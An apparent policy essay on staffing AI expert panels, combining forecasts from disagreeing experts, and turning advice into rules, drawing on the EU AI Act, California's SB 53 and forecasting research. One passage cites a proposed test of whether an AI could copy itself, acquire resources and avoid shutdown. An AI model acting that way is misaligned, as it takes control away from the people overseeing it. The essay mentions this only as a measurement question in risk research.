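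Quotas do less harm on a large panel that works in small teams. If the Commission picks the right three people for each task, a member who knows little about evaluations never has to run one, though all 60 members still have an equal vote on alerts. On a panel of 12 where everyone works on everything, even three weak appointments would be a serious loss. The benefit of quotas is political. National authorities can ask the Scientific Panel for help, and they may trust it more if they had a chance to put forward their own experts.

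A larger panel also takes longer to appoint. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts from August, because its own investigative powers would not begin for another year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was nobody to issue an alert. The Commission could have appointed 15 people first, with one or two from each of the eight areas, and added the rest later. This smaller panel could have begun work sooner, though member states with no seat in the first group would have objected.

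The entry requirements favour established academics. A researcher with 100 papers can easily prove "scientific impact", while someone who has spent three years testing unreleased models may have signed agreements that prevent her from publishing much of her work. The phrase "equivalent experience" lets the Commission appoint her anyway, if the people reading the applications can recognise good unpublished work. They could ask every candidate to explain one test they designed and what went wrong with it. Senior people are still valuable because they have seen earlier predictions fail and may find it easier to tell a minister something unwelcome.

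### Pay and terms

The EU pays members who serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel's most independent work is therefore unpaid, and the AI Office decides which tasks are paid even though an alert might expose its own inaction. Professors can do unpaid work because a university pays their salary, but independent evaluators may not be able to, especially since the rules keep them from taking contracts with AI companies that could affect their independence. Paying every member for a fixed number of days a year, regardless of who chose the task, would solve most of these problems at a modest cost.

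Two years is a reasonable term in a field that changes this fast. But all 60 terms, including those of any replacements, end in the middle of 2028. Some members' knowledge will be out of date if the Commission renews nearly everyone, but if it renews hardly anyone, the new panel will have to learn from the beginning how to handle confidential evidence and work with the AI Office. Replacing half the panel each year would avoid both problems. The UN's three-year terms suit a body that writes annual reports, since members can learn from the response to their first report.

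### A 12-seat panel for one question

Most regulators don't need 60 advisers. Suppose a national regulator has to decide what a developer must show about biological weapons before publishing a new model's weights. The evidence has to come first because publication can't be undone.

| Seats | Who | What they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Evaluators who have tested new models for dangerous biological knowledge in the past year | Which tests would reveal a dangerous ability |
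| 1 | Researcher who has removed the safeguards from published models | How easily other people could do the same |
| 1 | Virologist who still works in a laboratory | Which steps are hard, and whether a model's advice on them is correct |
| 1 | Someone who trains laboratory beginners | Where beginners fail, and whether AI would help them |
| 1 | Biosecurity specialist | Who might try, and what else would stop them |
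| 1 | Designer of randomised trials | How large a trial has to be, and what it could miss |
| 1 | Engineer who has trained large models and has left the industry | Whether developers could supply the evidence, and how soon |
| 2 | Regulatory lawyer and former enforcement official | Whether the duty is lawful, and how to prove a breach |
| 1 | Economist | What the tests cost, and who would stop publishing models |
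| 1 | Developer who builds medical or scientific software on published models | What users would lose |

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the panel needs a trial designer. In that trial, 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the original had. The trial designer would also make a good chair, since designing such trials means working with both biologists and AI evaluators.

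The regulator should put the question in writing and publish an open call for four weeks. It should ask candidates for two pages on what they have recently built, tested or enforced, instead of a list of publications. No panel member should hold shares in an AI developer or have a job or paid contract with one, and no more than two members should come from the same institution. The panel should include a software developer who knows what people do with published models. Because she has a stake in keeping model weights available, an economist on the panel should check her cost estimates.

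Current employees of AI companies would appear as witnesses, including at least one from a company that publishes its model weights and one from a company that doesn't. The government would have to say beforehand how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' panel.

All 12 members should be able to read the confidential evidence under a secrecy agreement. Any four could ask for a document, and the regulator would have to explain a refusal in writing. With three weeks for selection and 16 for the work, the panel could report 23 weeks after the call opened. If each member worked 20 days at €1,000 a day, fees would total €240,000. The panel would dissolve after reporting, but the regulator could bring it back a year later and replace anyone who had stopped doing the work that qualified them.

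A panel this small, unlike the EU's, has only one virologist and one economist, so the other members may not notice if either makes a mistake. The regulator should send each one's part of the draft to two outside specialists in the same field.

A different question needs different experts. If the regulator were asking whether employers may use AI to reject job applicants, it should replace the virologist, the laboratory trainer and the biosecurity specialist with an employment lawyer, a statistician who studies discrimination, and a sociologist who has watched recruiters use the software.

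## How to get a usable answer from experts who disagree

Members of a well-chosen panel can read the same evidence and still disagree. On some questions about AI, qualified people's predictions differ by decades, and a regulator often has to act before they agree. The regulator can still get useful advice if it finds out what they disagree about and how accurate such predictions have been in the past.

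### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the institute's survey from April and May 2026, which asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

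The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. People who quote "2050" often leave out the condition that it happens at all. Multiplying the median expert's conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

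These figures measure how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts differ from one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all the panel's questions. Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2040 and another in 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within their forecasts averages 100 and the variance between them is also 100, so the total is 200, a standard deviation of about 14 years. Telling an official "2050, give or take ten years" would leave out half of the variance.

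### What they disagree about

Some disagreements are about definitions. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own post defines AGI differently, as a system that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The survey question also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects colleagues to be slow to admit it should give a later date than they expect for AGI itself.

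Some disagreements are about facts. One adviser may have seen unpublished test results that the others haven't, and showing everyone the results may end the argument.

Experts who accept the same facts can still have different models of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths to 2030: progress slows because data or energy runs short, continues at its recent pace, or speeds up because AI helps to do AI research. Experts can differ in this way even when they agree on a number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attributed the building of data centres and the high value of AI companies to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue. Those two groups would give a regulator very different advice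 about what happens next.

The last kind of disagreement is about values. Two advisers who agree on how likely a model is to be dangerous may still recommend different rules, because they disagree about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. More forecasting won't resolve that disagreement, and elected officials have to settle it.

A regulator can find out why experts disagree by asking them all to give a numerical answer to the same written question, with every term defined. It should then let them share evidence and ask again. If their answers still differ, they probably have different models of AI progress. If they give similar answers but recommend different policies, they disagree about values.

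### How well experts forecast

The best-known test of expert forecasting is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between the 1980s and 2003 he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or no change. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration (how closely their probabilities matched how often the events happened) and on whether they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't.

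The experts did roughly as well as someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did barely better in their own field than well-read outsiders. They beat students who had read only a short briefing, so knowledge helped up to a point. People who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

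The AI panel's record is short, and its errors on benchmarks have been large. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, more than four years earlier than predicted.

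That miss is real but smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A score of 14% means solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that two of them had solved the same one. With so few problems, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's score runs from about 12% to 62%.

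Other forecasts erred in the same direction. The institute had found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. In its spring 2026 survey, it asked forecasters to predict the length of software task, as measured by METR, that the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, which it measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

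Experts also overestimate the danger of AI at times. Specialists and forecasters greatly overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help a beginner in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for experts' underestimates by assuming that AI is always more dangerous than they think.

People who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its future, partly because they get so little feedback on long-range forecasts. A researcher who changes a training method often learns within days whether it worked, but she has to wait until 2040 to learn whether her forecast for that year was right. That forecast also depends on electricity supply, investors and the law, which she may never have studied. She does have an advantage in predicting the next few months, because she may have seen models that nobody outside her company has.

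Stating uncertainty well is a further skill, and most experts lack it. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), 73% of 322 experts from older studies in many fields scored below the usual calibration cut-off of 0.05. *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts* (Colson and Cooke) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

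### Delphi rounds

Delphi is the simplest procedure for expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' numerical judgements in a structured way. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND and published an early experiment in 1963. A regulator might use it to ask experts what percentage of beginners would complete Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks with help from this year's best model.

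1. A facilitator asks each expert privately for an estimate, a range and the reasons for both.
2. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the spread and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert revises the estimate or explains why it should stay the same. Those far from the median give their reasons in more detail.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop moving, usually after two to four rounds, and reports the final median and spread.

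Anonymity keeps a famous member from swaying the others, but people may still move towards the median just because it is the median. In Dalkey and Helmer's experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the final estimates were closer to the truth.

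In a related procedure called IDEA, experts investigate the question, give a private estimate, see and discuss everyone's answers, then privately estimate again. The facilitator averages the final estimates. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, describes a test in which 58 experts in eight groups predicted 13 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion improved the final answers, and the group average was often more accurate than the middle-ranked individual. Some individuals beat their group, but nobody could have identified them by their credentials.

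### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Besides the regulator's question, the experts answer test questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to these, but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that.

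Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. Let p be those four expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s the shares an expert actually achieved, and N the number of test questions. The mismatch is

D = 2N × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s/p).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least as large as the one observed by chance. Cooke calculates it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

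The information score rewards narrow ranges. If r is the share of all possible values that lies in each interval, then for one question

information = the sum, over the four intervals, of p × ln(p/r).

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score on the test questions, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The weights are then scaled to add up to 100%.

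Suppose three experts answer ten test questions and then the question about beginners in the laboratory. Possible answers run from 0% to 100%, so expert A's intervals of 0–5, 5–15, 15–40 and 40–100 cover 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 of the range. Her information score is 0.05 ln(1) + 0.45 ln(4.5) + 0.45 ln(1.8) + 0.05 ln(0.083), or 0.82. For simplicity, assume that each expert's average information score on the test questions is the same as on this one, and that the cut-off is 0.05.

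| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Answer (5th percentile, median, 95th) | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 5%, 15%, 40% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 81% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 19% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 50%, 60%, 70% | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most certain, but six of the ten true values fell outside his ranges. The next table combines the experts' whole probability distributions, not just their medians.

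| Weights | Combined median | 90% range | Chance that over half of beginners succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three | 36% | 6% to 69% | 40% |
| Cooke's | 18% | 5% to 56% | 7% |
| Equal for A and B, none for C | 23% | 6% to 59% | 12% |

Most of the change comes from dropping C, which is well justified. The rest comes from giving A four times B's weight, which isn't justified, because Hanea and Nane use the same two sets of counts to show that both experts are well calibrated and that ten questions are too few to rank them. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions for a typical study.

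In the full method, software tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answer scores best on the test questions. This can leave nearly every expert with no weight. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* gives the scores of 11 experts on an invasive fish in Lake Erie. Their calibration ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, and nine scored above 0.05, but one expert got all the weight. Cooke argues that this doesn't reject the others, because the remaining expert's answers already capture theirs. That may be true statistically, but after announcing a panel of 11, a regulator would struggle to defend a rule based on one person's numbers.

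### Does weighting work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 studies. They scored each combination of the experts' answers by multiplying its calibration by its information. Cooke's weights scored higher in 32 studies, but this test used the same questions that had been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good.

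Cooke's weights did better than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, their answers were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. A regulator worried about rare disasters may reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found an advantage across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against his method, because it takes weight away from whoever answered that question well. He is right, but this doesn't show how large the advantage would have been in a fair test.

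Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, doubted that weighting experts unequally brings significant benefits, because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015), replying under the same title, complained that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable test of it, so a regulator should rely more on outsiders such as Hemming and colleagues, who found that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to, and that its main value is in checking whichever combination one uses.

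For AI, a regulator can write test questions about next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of incident reports, but not about catastrophes that have never happened. An expert who predicts benchmarks well may still be poor at estimating the chance of a pandemic. Test questions are probably most useful for spotting someone like expert C, after which weighting the others equally is good enough.

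### Adversarial collaboration

Averaging experts' opinions can't show which side is right. In an adversarial collaboration, a procedure that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, people who disagree design a test together. Each side first states the other's view in terms the other accepts. They then look for an observation on which their predictions differ, and write down those predictions and how much each possible result would change their minds. A neutral third person runs the test or keeps the data. Both sides then publish the result together and say where they still interpret it differently.

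Debate without such a test may change little. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks, with incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

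The institute then tried the collaborative approach. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The most useful test they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. Officials could still learn from the exercise not to expect agreement soon and which result to watch for.

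### A consensus text or a record of dissent

A panel can publish one agreed text or record who disagrees and why. Governments like a single text because it is easy to cite, but the panel may leave out whatever its members can't agree on. In 2007 the UN's climate panel gave a range for sea-level rise that excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists didn't understand them well enough. A coastal planner who read only the numbers would have missed one of the largest risks.

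Contributors to the two main international reports on AI don't have to agree with everything in them. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over their text, took comments from a panel with nominees from over 30 countries, and say that the report doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. An official can't tell from these general disclaimers which points the contributors dispute.

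The two summaries treat uncertainty about the pace of progress differently. Bengio and colleagues list the possibilities, saying progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically". The UN panel makes a conditional forecast: "If this rate of improvement continues, AI agents will soon complete tasks" that take human programmers days or weeks. The first version is more useful because a reader can see the alternatives and what might cause each one. But Bengio and colleagues don't say how many experts favour each path, so a view that two people hold looks the same as one that fifty hold.

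The UN panel also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, that length would grow to 64 times the original if it doubles every four months, but only about 11 times if it doubles every seven. Which rate is right could therefore determine whether a rule is out of date before it takes effect.

An official shouldn't treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir contributed to both.

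A panel that advises a regulator should write a joint statement of what its members agree on, and add a short entry for each dispute that could change the regulator's decision. Each entry should give the number of people on each side, their reasons and any relevant interests. Without the numbers, one determined dissenter can make a settled question look open.

### When the experts still disagree

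Before spending more time on a dispute, the regulator should check whether it affects the decision. Suppose some members of the 12-seat panel put the chance that a model is dangerous at 6% and the others put it at 30%. If officials think missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, extra duties are worth imposing when the chance is above 4.8%, so both estimates justify them. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%, and the decision depends on which estimate officials accept.

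In that case the decision-maker needs the range and the reasons for it rather than the average. The panel might write: "Seven of us put the chance at 4% to 8%, because beginners rarely notice when a model is wrong. Five put it at 20% to 35%, because newer models make fewer mistakes." An average of about 15% would match nobody's estimate and fall just below the threshold.

The panel should then look for an observation that would be much more likely under one view than the other. Suppose the seven expect 10% of beginners to complete the laboratory tasks with the newest model, and the five expect 30%. A trial with 40 beginners could be enough, because the predictions are so far apart. If four succeed, that result is about 100 times as likely under the first view as under the second. If eight succeed, the result is only about twice as likely under the second view, and the panel will have learned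 little. If either side can't name a result that would change its estimate, the panel should tell the official.

If the regulator has to decide before the trial can be run, it can impose duties that expire on a fixed date and run the trial before then. The experts on both sides should write down their predictions before the trial starts.

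## How to get advice into rules and enforcement

Even when a panel records its disagreements clearly, officials still have to turn its advice into duties that bind companies, and someone has to notice when a company breaks them. Experts can advise on both tasks through several routes, which differ in speed, how much confidential information the advisers see, how independent they are, and whether anyone has to act on the advice.

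### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Access to confidential information | Independence | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff inside government | Days, once hired | High | Free of companies, but answerable to ministers | Whatever powers the agency has |
| Secondments and fellowships | Months to arrange, then days | High, with clearance | Depends on who pays them and where they work next | None of their own |
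| Hearings | Weeks | Low | Mixed, since many witnesses have a stake | None |
| Commissioned reports | 6 to 12 months | Usually low | High if the authors control the text | None until lawmakers act |
| Expert drafting of a code | About a year | Some | High if the drafters have no company ties | Voluntary, but useful for proving compliance |
| Standards bodies | Several years | Some, through their members | Often low, since companies supply many of the drafters | Strong in the EU |
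| Auditors required by law | Usually a yearly cycle | High | Low if the company chooses and pays them | Depends on what follows a bad audit |

Technical staff inside government can answer officials' questions the same day, but what they achieve depends on their agency's powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests some of the most capable models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. It can't demand access or stop a release, whereas the EU AI Office has legal powers over both. Staff also answer to politicians, so a regulator still needs outsiders who can publish unwelcome conclusions.

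Secondments can fill gaps faster than permanent hiring. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies for two years, extendable to four. The agency gets someone with recent technical experience, but tends to lose them around the time they have learned how rules are made.

Hearings put a company's claims on the record, where a rival or a former employee can contradict them. But hearings are a poor way to explain anything complicated, such as why METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ so much.

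Standards bodies are slow, but their work can have a strong legal effect. EU law presumes that a company following an official European standard meets the duties the standard covers. The people who write standards are often those whose employers can afford to send them to meetings for years. The European bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems. Standards for general-purpose models may not arrive until August 2027 or later, according to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide on an independent website about the EU AI Act.

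Most regulators will need more than one way to get expert advice. A commissioned report can set out the options before anyone drafts a rule, but the experts who wrote it will have finished their work by the time a company breaks the rule. To enforce it, regulators need staff or auditors who can read a test log.

### From the California report to SB 53

California's law on the most capable models shows how much can change between a report and a statute. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, and asked three people for advice on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college.

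Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. Academics, companies and non-profits each sent at least a quarter of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final version, came out on 17 June and summarised the criticisms and the group's changes. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 did |
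|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices, security practices and testing before release | Included, though companies may redact trade secrets |
| Make developers disclose how they got their data, and track how people use the models | Left out |
| Tell the public how much access outside evaluators had, who paid them and what they may reveal | Cut down to the extent of their involvement |
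| Have independent outsiders assess the risks | Developers must describe their approach to using outsiders, but needn't use any |
| Protect researchers who test models in the public interest | Left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Included, but only for employees who work on critical safety incidents |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Included |
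| Start with a narrow definition of an incident | Included |
| Don't use training compute alone as a threshold | Followed for the full duties, but not for the basic ones |
| Make thresholds easy to change | Weakened to yearly recommendations to the Legislature |

The recommendation on outside assessment came closest to becoming law before lawmakers dropped it. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers can't fully understand the risks of their models alone, and that outsiders are more numerous, more varied in background and independent. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly independent audits to carry out this advice. The audits would have started in 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers had removed them by September.

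They also edited the advice. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as "key instruments" for transparency. In AGORA's copy of the law, the opening findings repeat that sentence but omit third-party evaluations.

A smaller cut may matter nearly as much. The July bill would have required developers to state how long outside evaluators had with a model, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had put on their testing and on what they could disclose. The final law requires large developers to state only how far such evaluators were involved. The public knows from METR's voluntary disclosure that OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions, and SB 53 wouldn't clearly have required OpenAI to disclose this.

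Lawmakers also used one piece of the working group's advice to justify a measure the group had doubts about. The committee cited the group's criticism of compute thresholds when it added a revenue threshold. But Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. They did accept that a revenue exemption might suit a law meant to protect start-ups, which gave lawmakers some support. Still, someone who read only the committee's account could easily think the experts had asked for a revenue threshold.

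Other parts of the advice went into SB 53 almost unchanged. The working group had proposed judging any threshold by how early a developer can tell that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The law requires the Department of Technology to consider all three when it recommends new definitions.

Most of the measures that survived resemble what the largest developers were already doing. According to the law's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. Most measures that would have given outsiders more power to examine a model failed. Lobbying probably explains part of this, though lawmakers could also reasonably doubt that there would be enough competent auditors.

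It is hard to know why each change happened, because the committee listed them together without separate reasons and no one had to publish a reason for each departure from the report. Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told a hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to a CalMatters transcript. Two months later the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, couldn't recall key details of the late changes to its whistleblower rules, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

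### The EU's code of practice

In the EU, experts themselves drafted the code of practice that explains how companies can meet the AI Act's broad duties for general-purpose models. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to take part. The office then appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Digital Watch's copy of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests), and a mix of genders and countries.

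Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer, led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies govern themselves. The eight vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

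Four of these 13 people also worked on the California report. Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, Reuel helped write it, and Bengio and Anderljung reviewed the draft. They may have been the best people for both jobs, but the overlap means the two texts aren't independent.

The drafters started from nearly 430 submissions to a public consultation and published a first draft of the code on 14 November 2024. About 1,000 stakeholders could then comment in online meetings, or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports 354 written submissions on that draft. The second draft appeared on 19 December, three weeks after comments closed, so the drafters had to read an average of 17 submissions a day while rewriting the code. A third draft followed in March 2025, and the final code on 10 July.

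Civil society groups objected to both the content and the process. In a March 2025 letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations complained that the third draft had moved child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. They argued that this could undermine the AI Act.

The drafters had a legal argument, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and older software can also violate people's rights. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights. The final code partly accommodated the critics by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. Only four risks are compulsory for every company: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control;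 cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can therefore consider a risk to fundamental rights and conclude that its model doesn't pose one.

The complaint about process came from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, which said in 2025 that separate workshops for model providers gave those companies privileged access. The Commission answered that it would share minutes of the workshops with everyone taking part, and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to talks as well. Private workshops are defensible, because a company won't explain its security in front of 1,000 people. But minutes are useful only if they record what each company asked for, so that readers can compare it with the next draft.

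The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Most of the other leading American developers signed, though xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both sides would also complain about a badly written code, so their complaints don't show that the drafters found the right balance.

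Until official standards exist, a company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, though the AI Office can still find that the company didn't do what it promised. A company that hasn't signed has to prove compliance in some other way. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* says that signing gives a company a presumption of compliance, but the Act reserves that presumption for official standards.

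The code also kept a requirement that California gave up: signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the AI Office should ask companies for evidence of their search. Advertising for four weeks and offering two days with the model is not enough effort to justify the exception.

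### Auditors required by law

An audit law turns expert advice into a recurring check. Someone must also choose the auditor, and it is usually the company being audited. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering yearly outside audits for the most advanced AI companies.

California has considered regulating AI auditors. An analysis of a 2025 version of the Legislature's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes a state register for them. To enrol, auditors would have to say which kinds of AI they intend to audit, list any certifications, and describe their procedures in enough detail for others to assess them. The last requirement is the most useful, since no certificate yet proves that someone can evaluate an advanced model. A later bill, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would create a state commission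 on AI standards and safety and have an agency publish standards stricter than the legal minimum.

New York City's experience shows how an audit requirement can fail. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these summaries from 391 employers and found 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. An audit law should therefore use a test of coverage that outsiders can apply.

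Who pays the auditors matters as well. The Indian state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to hire private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

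A regulator could set up the same kind of central fund for AI audits straight away. Random assignment is harder when only a few organisations can do the work. Checking is also harder, because two good evaluators can score the same model differently, whereas a second pollution inspector can measure the same chimney again. The regulator could still pay a second team to repeat a small share of the tests.

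### How often officials follow advice

*How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay for research results, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In another, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

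That is a large effect for a short briefing, but a reminder letter is about the easiest advice for a politician to accept. It costs little, brings in money and has no organised opponents. AI audits are expensive and have opponents with lawyers, so briefing legislators on them would probably have less effect.

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos tracked whether 30 US cities adopted small changes to their letters and other messages after testing them in 73 randomised trials. The cities had asked for these trials and had the results, but they adopted the tested change only 27% of the time. The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities kept the change in 67% of cases when it altered a message they already sent, compared with 12% when the message was new.

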